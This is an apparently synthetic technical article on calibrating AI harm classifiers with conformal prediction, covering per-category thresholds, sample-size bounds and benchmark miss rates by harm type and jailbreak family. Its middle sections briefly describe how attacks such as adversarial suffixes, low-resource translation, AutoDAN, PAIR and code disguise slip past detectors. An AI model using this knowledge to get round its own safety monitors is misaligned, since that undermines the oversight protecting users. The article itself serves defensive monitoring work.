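# Conformal calibration of miss rates by harm type and attack family

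## Harm classifiers, miss rates and conformal calibration

A harm classifier is a program that picks out harmful prompts sent to an AI model, such as requests for help with making a biological weapon. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for deciding how strict the classifier has to be. It uses a collection of prompts known to be harmful to set a threshold that keeps the share of harmful prompts the classifier misses below a limit the operator chooses. In its simplest form, the method treats all harmful prompts as one group. If the operator wants the limit to hold for each kind of harmful prompt, each kind needs its own threshold. The same short argument about ranks justifies both versions.

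### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The classifier scores each prompt, giving higher scores to prompts that are more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every prompt that scores at or above it. The system may then refuse a flagged prompt or only examine it more closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a slower, more accurate one.

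Some harm classifiers are small, dedicated models, and others are general-purpose language models given a written instruction to judge prompts. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems of both kinds from 17 developers. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, point out that deployed detectors often return only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level rather than a usable score. This leaves no threshold to adjust, so their method searches over the wording of the instruction instead.

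A classifier misses a harmful prompt when it scores the prompt below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm when it scores a harmless prompt at or above the threshold. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the system does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it does flag. Neither rate changes merely because harmful prompts become rarer in the traffic, since each is calculated separately within its own group of prompts.

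A miss can expose the system behind the classifier to an attack, while a false alarm mostly makes the product less useful, as Jawad and colleagues note. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study of warning systems for drivers and robots, describes the two extremes. A system that always warns has no misses and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and a system that never warns has the reverse. Between these extremes, how low both error rates can be depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap.

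The overlap varies widely by task. On plain harmful requests, the best system that Waibl and colleagues tested missed 5.1% and raised almost no false alarms. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the system with the fewest misses missed 4.7% but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, many of which looked like jailbreaks. On the same task, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but missed more attacks (13.6% against 9.5%).

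One way to choose a threshold is to fix the false alarm rate, which determines how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The miss rate then depends on the classifier's quality, and the operator has to measure it separately. With conformal calibration of the miss rate, the operator instead fixes the miss rate and accepts whatever false alarm rate results.

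### Harm types, attack families and the supply of examples

Harmful prompts vary by harm type and attack family. The harm type is what the user requests, such as help with self-harm, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The attack family is the method used to get past safeguards, such as role-play, translation into a language the model handles poorly, or encoding the text so that a filter cannot easily read it.

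Any harm type can be combined with any attack family. Waibl and colleagues used 11 harm types and 13 attack techniques, and built their jailbreak set by rewriting 720 plain requests, 620 of them harmful, into 6,406 disguised ones. In one example, a self-harm question about cold medicine keeps its harm type whether it is written with digits in place of letters, placed inside a role-play about an engineer at a power company, or put at the end of a list that opens with a harmless question about travel.

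There is no agreed list of attack families. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, classifies attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each prompt to a single class. Its jailbreak benchmark covers 12 hazard categories and attack families including role-playing, misdirection, encoding and switching between languages. *Guarding the Guardrails* lists seven families, among them impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. A guarantee for "role-play attacks" therefore depends on which definition of role-play the operator uses.

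To set a conformal threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled harmful prompts that the classifier was not trained on. Harmful examples come mostly from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, and from synthetic generation, in which a language model writes the prompts. For most harm types, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from earlier datasets and had a model generate 30. Anthropic trained the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on synthetic data that followed written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

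*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners who reused older datasets often kept those datasets' harm categories. One participant's data was mostly about illegal suggestions, because that seemed the most important and straightforward harm to cover.

If a classifier finds synthetic prompts unusually easy, a calibration set full of them would have scores that are too high, which would make the threshold too high as well. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from Mistral detected about 97% of harmful prompts, which looked suspicious because another Mistral model had written the synthetic ones. After Waibl and colleagues had those prompts paraphrased, the figure fell to 94%.

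### The conformal rule

Suppose the operator has n harmful calibration prompts and wants a miss rate of at most α. The rule has three steps:

1. Compute k = α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number.
2. Sort the n calibration scores and set the threshold at the k-th lowest.
3. Flag every prompt that scores at or above the threshold. If k is 0, flag everything.

Pooled calibration uses this rule to set a single threshold for all harmful prompts. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses the same rule to decide when a robot should refuse a planned movement, with unsafe movements in place of harmful prompts.

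The classifier misses a new harmful prompt with probability at most k/(n + 1), and k is chosen so that this bound is no more than α. This guarantee holds if the n calibration prompts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 prompts is equally likely.

We first assume that no two scores are equal and rank all n + 1 scores, the n calibration scores and the new prompt's score, from lowest to highest. The classifier misses the new prompt if its score is below the threshold, which is the k-th lowest calibration score. This happens when at most k − 1 calibration scores are below the new score, which means the new score is among the k lowest of all n + 1. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1).

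Ties can lower the probability of a miss but cannot raise it. The classifier flags a prompt whose score equals the threshold, so a miss requires a score strictly below the k-th lowest calibration score. If equal scores are ordered at random, a missed prompt is still among the k lowest, and the new prompt is equally likely to take each place. The probability of a miss is therefore at most k/(n + 1).

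With n = 199 and α = 2%, α(n + 1) = 0.02 × 200 = 4, so k = 4 and the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. If the lowest scores in the calibration set are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.36, the threshold is 0.31. Three of the 199 calibration prompts, about 1.5%, score below it. The 199 scores divide the scale into 200 intervals, and a new harmful prompt's score is equally likely to fall in any of them. The prompt goes unflagged if its score falls in one of the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/200, or 2%.

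Rounding k down matters when there are few prompts. With 198 prompts, α(n + 1) is 3.98, so k drops to 3 and the bound tightens to 3/199, or about 1.5%. The threshold is then stricter than the 2% limit requires, which causes some extra false alarms. With 48 prompts or fewer, k is 0, and this rule can guarantee a miss rate of at most 2% only by flagging everything.

Coarse scores can make the guarantee useless in practice, even though it still holds. If 30 of the 199 harmful prompts share the lowest score the classifier can give, the fourth-lowest score is also that lowest score, and the system flags all traffic. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal calibration to phishing emails, had a related problem, although it limits false alarms instead of misses. The coarse scores of a language model without special training left calibration with almost nothing to adjust at low false-alarm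 rates. Averaging repeated answers from the model gave a finer scale and a better trade-off.

### What exchangeability asks for

Exchangeability can be pictured as a guessing game in which someone tries to pick out the new harmful prompt after it has been shuffled together with the 199 calibration prompts. If the prompts are exchangeable, nothing in them gives the guesser a better than one in 200 chance of being right. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives two common cases of exchangeability, independent draws from one fixed source and random draws without replacement from one finite pool. Exchangeability doesn't require independence. For example, two coins that land on different sides three times out of four are exchangeable if heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads, even though each toss carries information about the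 other.

For a harm classifier, the assumption applies only to harmful prompts. The rule doesn't use harmless prompts, and the operator need not know what share of the traffic is harmful. However, the developers must finalize the classifier before anyone looks at the calibration prompts, as Mootz and colleagues state explicitly. A classifier trained on those prompts will tend to score them higher than new harmful prompts, so a new prompt's score will no longer be equally likely to take every rank among the calibration scores.

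Red-team and synthetic prompts meet the assumption only to the extent that they resemble what real attackers send. Leong (2026) warns in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that attackers who adapt to the classifier can make later prompts unlike the calibration set.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee's probability is over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new prompt. A different set of 199 prompts would have produced a different threshold, with a true miss rate of perhaps 1% or 3%. The guarantee is only that the miss rate, averaged over all such draws, is at most 2%.

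The guarantee also applies to each new prompt individually, so it doesn't rule out clusters of misses. Luo and colleagues note that a driver has little reason to care about clusters, since he or she will rarely meet more than one dangerous situation, but the owner of a large fleet may see many warnings fail at once. A company that screens millions of prompts is in the fleet owner's position, because many misses can occur together if a thousand people copy a jailbreak template that gets past the classifier.

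### Why a poor classifier gets the same guarantee

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of harm. Mootz and colleagues draw the same conclusion for robots, where the bound holds even for a badly trained classifier, though such a classifier typically refuses more safe actions.

Suppose a classifier ignores the prompt and picks a random number between 0 and 1. With 199 harmful calibration prompts and a 2% limit on misses, the threshold is the fourth-lowest score, which will be around 0.02. The system then misses about 2% of harmful prompts, as intended, but flags about 98% of harmless ones. A good classifier calibrated the same way also misses about 2%. It gives most harmful prompts high scores, so even the fourth-lowest may be higher than the scores of nearly all harmless prompts, and it then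 raises few false alarms.

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, worse scores raised the false-alarm rate of driver warnings but did not change the miss rate. With good scores, false alarms stayed below 1% in many of their set-ups. Mootz and colleagues compared three robot filter designs at the same conformal limit, and the design that best separated safe from unsafe movements refused the fewest safe ones. If false alarms are too frequent after calibration, the operator has to improve the classifier or accept a higher limit on misses.

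### Other losses

The rule above counts each harmful prompt as either caught or missed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any loss that has a known maximum B and never grows as the system becomes more cautious, such as the fraction of a tumour that an image model fails to mark. The method picks the least cautious setting at which the total loss on the calibration set, plus B, is at most α(n + 1). This keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the condition allows at most k − 1 misses on the calibration set, so the method again picks the k-th lowest score. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies this version to orders for synthetic DNA, calibrating on hazardous sequences alone.

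## How one overall miss rate can hide a failing category

Pooled calibration limits the average miss rate across all harmful prompts. The limit can hold even if the classifier misses most prompts in a rare category, because that category contributes little to the average.

### The α/w bound

A category is a group of harmful prompts that share a harm type, an attack family or both. Each category has a mixture weight, which is its share of all the harmful prompts the system meets. The overall miss rate M is the sum of each category's weight w times its miss rate m:

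M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Suppose a system meets three kinds of harmful prompt:

| Category | Weight | Miss rate | Weight × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Self-harm | 8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Bioweapons | 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| All harmful prompts | 100% | | 2.14% |

This classifier misses half of bioweapons prompts, even though its overall miss rate is only 2.1%. These prompts are only 2% of the harmful traffic but account for almost half of the misses.

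No term in the sum is negative, so no term can exceed the total. If the overall miss rate is at most α, then wm ≤ α for every category, so m ≤ α/w. With α = 2.14%, this bound is 2.4% for fraud and 27% for self-harm. For bioweapons it is 107%, which places no limit on the miss rate because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

Nobody can tighten the bound without more information, because a classifier that caught everything outside a category of weight w and missed a share α/w inside it would have an overall miss rate of exactly α. If w is α or less, the classifier can miss every prompt in the category and still meet the limit.

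The guarantee from pooled calibration has the same weakness. It limits the probability of missing a harmful prompt drawn at random from the mix, which is again a weighted sum of the categories' miss rates. In the earlier example with 199 calibration prompts and a 2% limit, three prompts scored below the threshold. If 2% of the calibration prompts, or about four, concerned bioweapons, all three could be among them. The rule uses only the scores, so it would set the same threshold if all three were about fraud.

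An operator could try to protect a rare category by tightening the overall limit. Holding the bioweapons miss rate to 5% this way would require an α of 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. The conformal rule then needs at least 999 calibration prompts to avoid flagging everything, and with exactly 999 it sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score. That threshold would apply to all traffic, so all users would face more false alarms.

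The overall rate can also mislead an operator comparing two classifiers. Suppose a new version halves the miss rate for fraud to 0.5% but raises the rate for bioweapons to 70%. The overall rate falls from 2.14% to 2.09%, so the new version looks slightly better.

### Differences between harm types

Real classifiers differ this much from one harm type to another. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models, which are classifiers that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs. The benchmark has more than 100,000 examples, which language models wrote to break, or narrowly comply with, specific rules in published policies. The part based on Instagram's rules has 17,064 examples in 23 categories. About half are harmful, an average of roughly 370 per category.

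The miss rates here are one minus the reported recall, which is the share of harmful examples that a model flags. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, missed an average of 14.5% of harmful examples across the 23 Instagram categories. It missed 1.6% in cybersecurity and malicious code, but 48.4% in identity misrepresentation. A guard built on GPT-4o also missed 1.6% in the cybersecurity category, but 65.1% in identity misrepresentation.

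A plain average over 23 categories gives each a weight of 1/23, so a 2% limit on that average would allow a 46% miss rate in any one category if the other 22 had no misses.

Meta's guard models show how an average can improve while a category gets worse. Between Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4, the average miss rate on the Instagram categories fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, but the miss rate for human trafficking and exploitation rose from 44.1% to 55.9%.

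Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four open guard models on six existing safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. The averages over the six were:

| Guard model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |

WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with some of these benchmarks, which may inflate their results. ShieldGemma's high miss rate is partly due to its policy, which covers only four harm types. It missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which spans 14. Operators can expect similar gaps when their categories go beyond a guard model's policy.

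Hu also gave the task to general-purpose language models. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but 16% of those in XSTest, a benchmark designed to test for excessive caution. With about 100 harmful items per benchmark, sampling error is at most about ten percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap.

### Differences between attack families

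The gaps between attack families can be even wider. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals, such as activations or gradients. They ran each detector on four open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) against 12 attack families. They set the thresholds on harmless prompts from real users, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5% or 1%, then measured how many attacks each detector caught.

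They also measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 1 means every attack outscores every harmless prompt, and random scores would give 0.5. AUROC depends on how the prompts are ranked, not on any threshold.

The next table covers one of the detectors, MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Each cell gives the miss rate at the 5% target, followed by the AUROC in brackets.

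| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 88.6% (0.942) | 99.8% (0.918) | 0.0% (0.981) | 97.4% (0.850) |
| Zulu | 96.6% (0.902) | 24.8% (0.975) | 31.2% (0.958) | 89.2% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 6.4% (0.969) | 4.4% (0.984) | 89.2% (0.925) | 25.6% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 41.6% (0.922) | 13.8% (0.960) | 87.6% (0.928) | 21.2% (0.957) |
| PAIR | 23.2% (0.936) | 17.2% (0.956) | 9.4% (0.977) | 27.4% (0.939) |
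| Mean of all 12 families | 43.0% (0.935) | 25.8% (0.962) | 39.2% (0.943) | 44.6% (0.912) |

Each of the five families shown has 500 prompts. SAA puts the request into a fixed template and adds a suffix found by automated search. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the other four. Translation into Zulu exploits the weaker safety training that models have in languages with little text online. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, DrAttack splits a request into less suspicious parts, and PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt in response to the target's answers.

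On Llama-3, MTK missed about a quarter of attacks on average, but it missed nearly all SAA prompts and only 4.4% of AutoDAN prompts. The attacks it missed most also varied by model. On Mistral, it caught every SAA prompt but missed almost 90% of AutoDAN prompts. That SAA result was partly due to chance. Across 50 random seeds, which determine the reference prompts MTK uses, among other things, its median miss rate for SAA on Mistral was about 70%.

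The other detectors had similar gaps. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs caught fewer than a fifth of the prompts in some family of at least 50 prompts, even though the AUROC for that family was 0.85 or higher. Nine pairs still had such a family when Tehabsim and colleagues left out SAA, and in eight of the nine it was Zulu. At the 1% target, no pair had an average catch rate above 41.6% across the families. One pair caught 9.8% of SAA attacks at that target, and the other 15 caught at most 0.4%.

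A much simpler detector did far better on SAA. It measures perplexity, or how improbable text is to a language model, and it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target. But averaged over all 12 families, it missed about 75% to 88% of attacks at the 5% target.

One experiment separates the effect of attack family from that of harm type. The original SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues applied the same construction to 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix therefore caused most of the misses on these two models, and guarantees by harm type alone would not have revealed the problem.

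Filters that read only the text have uneven coverage too. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on attacks built from 417 harmful prompts. Among the attacks aimed at Llama-3.1-8B, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of prompts from CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a code-completion task, and 75% from AdvPrompter, which uses a specially trained model to write a suffix. InjecGuard flagged 100% of the CodeChameleon prompts but only 17% of the AdvPrompter prompts. PromptGuard flagged at least 99% of the prompts from each of nine attacks, which is useful only if it also lets most harmless prompts through.

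### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

A high miss rate in one category can have two causes. The classifier may rank the category's prompts well above most harmless ones, but the threshold is slightly too high for them. Or it may fail to rank them above harmless prompts. Calibration can correct the threshold while flagging few additional harmless prompts, but it can make up for poor ranking only by flagging a great many.

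MTK's low detection rate for SAA on Llama-2 came from where the threshold was set. The detector caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%, because the SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold that gave the 5.4% rate.

An idealized case shows how this fits with an AUROC of 0.942. If every attack in a family scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks, and one that flags 7% would catch them all. Conformal calibration on examples from the family would find the lower threshold, because it sets the threshold using the scores of harmful prompts.

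HiddenDetect, another of the four detectors, ranks SAA prompts poorly on Llama-3. Its AUROC there is 0.090, which means a randomly chosen SAA prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt only 9% of the time.

A short argument gives the least that a low miss rate can cost in such a case. Suppose a threshold has miss rate m in the category and false-alarm rate F. Pick one attack and one harmless prompt at random. The attack scores at or above the threshold and the harmless prompt scores below it with probability (1 − m)(1 − F). Whenever that happens, the attack has the higher score, so the product cannot exceed the AUROC, A. Rearranging gives

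F ≥ 1 − A/(1 − m)

To reach a miss rate of 2%, HiddenDetect would have to flag at least 90% of harmless prompts. A linear classifier trained on Llama-3's activations has an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, so it would have to flag at least 40%. For MTK on Llama-2, the minimum is about 4%.

The inequality gives only a minimum for the false-alarm rate, and the actual rate can be much higher. The threshold for a 2% limit on misses depends on the lowest-scoring few percent of the category, and AUROC gives little information about them. A family can have a high average rank and still include a few prompts that the classifier scores as entirely harmless. To find the actual rate, the operator has to calibrate on the category and count the false alarms.

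Fixing a poor ranking requires changing the classifier, which can worsen detection in other categories. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 reference prompts that MTK uses with prompts built like SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

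Telling the two causes apart requires scores for both the category's prompts and harmless ones. Kang and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers at default settings, so WildGuard's 48.4% miss rate for identity misrepresentation could have either cause. Open guard models assign a probability to the answer "unsafe", but the team did not use it because they saw no clear evidence that it matches the true chance of harm. An operator could still use that probability as the score for conformal calibration.

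## Setting a separate threshold for each category

Mondrian calibration applies the conformal rule separately to each category of harmful prompt, so each gets its own threshold and limit on misses. This prevents a low miss rate for fraud from offsetting a high one for bioweapons.

### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Divide harmful prompts into categories that don't overlap, with a fixed rule for assigning each prompt to one of them.
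2. Choose a limit α for each category.
3. Sort the calibration set into the categories.
4. Apply the conformal rule within each category, using that category's limit and its own number of calibration prompts, n. This gives each category its own k and its own threshold.
5. Flag a new prompt if it scores at or above the threshold for its category.

The fifth step assumes that the system knows the new prompt's category, which in practice it often has to guess.

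The limits can differ. An operator might accept more misses for fraud than for bioweapons:

| Category | Calibration prompts | Limit | α(n + 1) | k | Bound on misses, k/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 399 | 5% | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Self-harm | 199 | 2% | 4 | 4 | 2% |
| Bioweapons | 149 | 1% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67% |

The method comes from *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, a working paper by Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman. The project's web page, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, lists it among the research that led to a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. The name refers to the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known canvases are made up of separate rectangles.

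Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapted the method to the setting used here, where developers train a model once and calibrate it on separate data. His example is a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and he notes that both groups could object to the 5% figure. He also explains why limits might differ between categories. In spam filtering, for instance, losing a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

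*GridAnchor* (2026) applies the method to claims that AI agents make about an energy system, such as its load or voltage. It calibrates six types of claim separately because their scores follow different distributions. It limits the false-alarm rate instead of the miss rate, but the calculation is the same.

### Why the guarantee holds in each category

The earlier argument about ranks applies unchanged within each category. For self-harm, it requires only that the 199 self-harm calibration prompts and the new self-harm prompt be exchangeable. The calculation doesn't use prompts from other categories.

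In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the whole collection of prompts is exchangeable, the prompts within each category are too. Exchangeability makes every ordering of the calibration prompts and the new prompt equally likely. Shuffling only the self-harm prompts among the places they already occupy gives another of these orderings, with self-harm prompts still in the same places. The self-harm prompts are therefore exchangeable among themselves. This argument works only if a prompt's category depends on the prompt itself and not on its place in the ordering.

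However, the proof in *GridAnchor* assumes exchangeability only within each class, which is easier to satisfy than exchangeability across the whole collection. A red team can write as many bioweapons prompts as self-harm prompts even if self-harm is far more common in real traffic. That imbalance could invalidate the guarantee under pooled calibration, because the calibration set would not resemble the traffic. Mondrian calibration only requires the bioweapons prompts to resemble those that real users send.

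### The smallest usable calibration set

A category with too few examples gets no useful threshold. To avoid flagging everything, k must be at least 1. This means α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 calibration prompts in the category, a 1% limit needs 99 and a 0.1% limit needs 999. Below the minimum, the operator has to flag the whole category, relax the limit or borrow information from other categories.

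When a category has only the minimum number of calibration prompts, its threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single prompt determines it. If someone has mislabelled a harmless prompt as harmful and the classifier gives it a score of 0.01, the threshold for the category drops to 0.01. Coarse scores, which caused trouble in *ConformalGuard*, are also a greater problem here because several prompts may share the lowest possible score.

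Every category must meet the minimum, so finer divisions require more harmful calibration prompts. The 11 harm types and 13 attack techniques in BELLS-O would give 143 combinations, which would need at least 14,157 such prompts in total at a 1% limit. That is more than twice the number of prompts in the benchmark's entire jailbreak set.

Categories can also become too narrow for a useful guarantee. Proofs by Vovk and by Angelopoulos and colleagues rule out a useful guarantee for each individual prompt. If no exact prompt has a positive probability of appearing, a method that kept the miss rate at or below α for every harmful prompt, whatever the distribution, would also have to flag harmless prompts with probability at least 1 − α.

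### On-average and high-confidence guarantees

The guarantee so far is an on-average guarantee, which limits only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets. But the operator draws one set and may use the resulting threshold for months. A high-confidence guarantee ensures that the true miss rate of that particular threshold is at most α, except with a small probability δ of drawing an unlucky calibration set. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%.

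The difference between the two depends on how much the true miss rate varies across calibration sets. If the scores are continuous and the prompts are independent draws from one source, the true miss rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

To see why, we can replace each calibration score with the share of all prompts in the category that score below it. For continuous scores, these shares behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true miss rate is the share for the threshold, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of these numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The distribution's mean is k/(n + 1), as in the on-average guarantee, and its shape depends only on n and k, not on the classifier's quality.

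With n = 199 and k = 4, the true miss rate has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. It lies between about 0.7% and 3.9% nine times in ten.

The probability of exceeding the limit comes from a binomial formula. The true miss rate is above α when fewer than k of the n calibration prompts fall in the lowest-scoring share α of the category. The probability of this is

P(true miss rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

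where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts from n. For 199 prompts and a 2% limit, the formula gives:

| Threshold | Average miss rate | Probability that the true miss rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-lowest score | 2.0% | 43.5% |
| Third-lowest score | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Second-lowest score | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Lowest score | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The on-average rule sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, which breaks the 2% limit more than two times in five. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the operator has to use the lowest score instead. In the earlier example, that would lower the threshold from 0.31 to 0.08 and cause more false alarms.

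Simulations show the same problem. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold so that the more serious error occurred in at most 5% of the relevant sample. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, considered 50 calibration examples with a 10% limit. The ordinary conformal threshold had a 43% chance of exceeding the limit, and correcting it for 90% confidence reduced that chance to 3.4%.

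A larger calibration set doesn't make the on-average rule's miss rate exceed the limit less often. With 1,999 prompts and a 2% limit, the probability of exceeding it is about 48%. But the excess is usually much smaller, because the standard deviation of the miss rate falls to about 0.3 percentage points.

For a high-confidence guarantee, the operator picks the largest k for which the binomial formula gives at most δ. Tong and colleagues and Zwart both use this rule, in different notation. The software library SSBC implements it for two classes and accepts a separate limit and confidence level for each. The cost of the extra confidence shrinks as the calibration set grows, as the values of k for a 2% limit show:

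| Calibration prompts | k, on average | k, 95% confidence | Average miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 499 | 10 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 999 | 20 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 1,999 | 40 | 30 | 1.5% |

High confidence also raises the minimum sample. Even the lowest calibration score is too high a threshold if none of the n prompts falls in the lowest-scoring share α of the category, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. This must be at most δ, which gives the bound stated in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018):

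n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, the exact binomial formula requires at least 59 prompts for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α for a limit of α. Vovk also gives a simpler rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can differ from its expected value, but that rule would require almost 15,000 prompts for a 1% limit at the same confidence.

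Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the high-confidence guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, namely that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Attack collections can easily violate this assumption. The original SAA prompts, for example, all share one underlying request, so 500 of them are not independent examples of what attackers might ask for.

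### Checking a threshold with binomial limits

The same binomial calculation can put an upper limit on the miss rate of a threshold already in use. The operator runs the classifier on n new harmful prompts from the category and counts the misses. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the highest miss rate at which the probability of getting that many misses or fewer is at least δ.

If the classifier misses 3 of 199 new prompts, the observed miss rate is 1.5%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3.9%. If it misses none of 59, the upper limit is just under 5%, and 59 is the smallest sample that can give a limit of 5% or less.

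The high-confidence rule for choosing k is equivalent to using the highest calibration score whose Clopper–Pearson limit is at most α as the threshold. Testing this threshold on the data used to choose it doesn't give too favourable a result, as it normally would, because without ties the k-th lowest score always has exactly k − 1 calibration prompts below it, so n, α and δ determine k before anyone looks at the scores.

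### A guarantee for all categories at once

A 95% guarantee for each of ten categories gives a weaker guarantee for all ten together. If each category's true miss rate has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit and the ten calibration sets are independent, the chance that all ten are within their limits is about 60%. Under the on-average rule, with 199 prompts per category and a 2% limit, that chance is only about 0.3%.

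A simple correction uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the chance of any failure across ten categories to at most 5%, the operator calibrates each category at 99.5% confidence, which allows each a 0.5% chance of failure. *SAFEVPR* (2026), a method for checking whether a camera has recognised a place correctly, divides its error allowance among five bins in the same way.

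The next table gives the minimum number of calibration prompts per category:

| Limit on misses | On average | 95% confidence in one category | 95% confidence in ten categories jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

For ten categories, the joint guarantee therefore needs at least 1,040 prompts in total at a 5% limit and 52,960 at a 0.1% limit.

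The union bound holds even if failures in different categories tend to occur together, for instance because one team wrote all the prompts. If the categories are independent, an exact calculation would lower the minimum for a 1% limit only slightly, from 528 to 525.

The minimum number of prompts per category grows slowly with the number of categories. With 100 categories instead of ten, a joint guarantee at a 1% limit needs 757 prompts per category instead of 528. The total is still more than 14 times as large because there are ten times as many categories.

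The operator can divide the 5% unequally, giving a smaller share to categories with many examples and a larger share to those with few.

### Choices to make before seeing the scores

The operator must choose the categories and limits before looking at the calibration scores. Suppose an operator with 199 self-harm prompts and a 2% limit notices that the four lowest-scoring prompts are oddly worded and moves them to a category called "unclear". The remaining 195 prompts give α(n + 1) = 3.92, so k is 3. The threshold becomes the third-lowest remaining score, which was the seventh lowest of the original 199.

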